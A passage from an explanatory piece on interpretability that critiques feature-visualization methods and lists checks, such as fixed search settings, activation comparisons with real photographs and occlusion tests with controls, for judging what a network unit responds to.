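Encouragingly, the model often predicted correctly which region would respond most to very unnatural images, even though it had learned only from responses to natural film. But each region's images were compared with images made for other regions, so a picture containing a face could produce the strongest response in a face region whatever else it contained. Ordinary photographs of faces might have worked just as well. The experiment supports the conclusion that a region responds to the broad category its images show, but it doesn't test whether every detail contributes to the response.

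### Checks that a user can run

Researchers usually choose the search settings by how the resulting images look, as in the work of Yosinski and colleagues and in DGN-AM. This favours images that match what the researcher expects to see. It is safer to choose the settings on some units, keep them fixed for the rest, and show randomly chosen units.

It also helps to repeat the search from several random starts and with regularizers based on different assumptions. Blurring and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels both remove fine texture, so if both produce images without it, that is no evidence that the unit ignores texture.

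It helps to record the synthetic image's activation alongside those of real photographs. If the highest activation from a photograph is 15 and the synthetic image reaches 200, one can run the search again, stop near 15, and check whether the same features appear. If they don't, the first synthetic image may show something that matters only at activations higher than real photographs produce.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to find hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining it with dataset examples. To make the comparison a real test, researchers should write down what the unit seems to respond to in the synthetic image before looking at the photographs, and include photographs with medium and low activations. Otherwise they can easily find something in the top photographs that fits the synthetic image. The combination can still mislead, because someone who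 can alter the network can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

Editing photographs tests the cause more directly. Suppose a synthetic image suggests that a unit responds to eyes, and a photograph of a dog gives an activation of 10. If covering the eyes lowers it to 4 and covering an equally large patch of fur lowers it only to 9, the eyes matter in that photograph. The fur patch is a necessary control because covering anything adds edges and removes detail. One can then paste the eyes into a photograph of something else. If the activation rises, the unit can respond to the eyes without the rest of the dog. If it doesn't, the eyes may work only in combination with a face, which might not be clear from a synthetic image that shows both. Repeating the test on many photographs, including some with moderate activations, would show how often eyes explain the unit's response.
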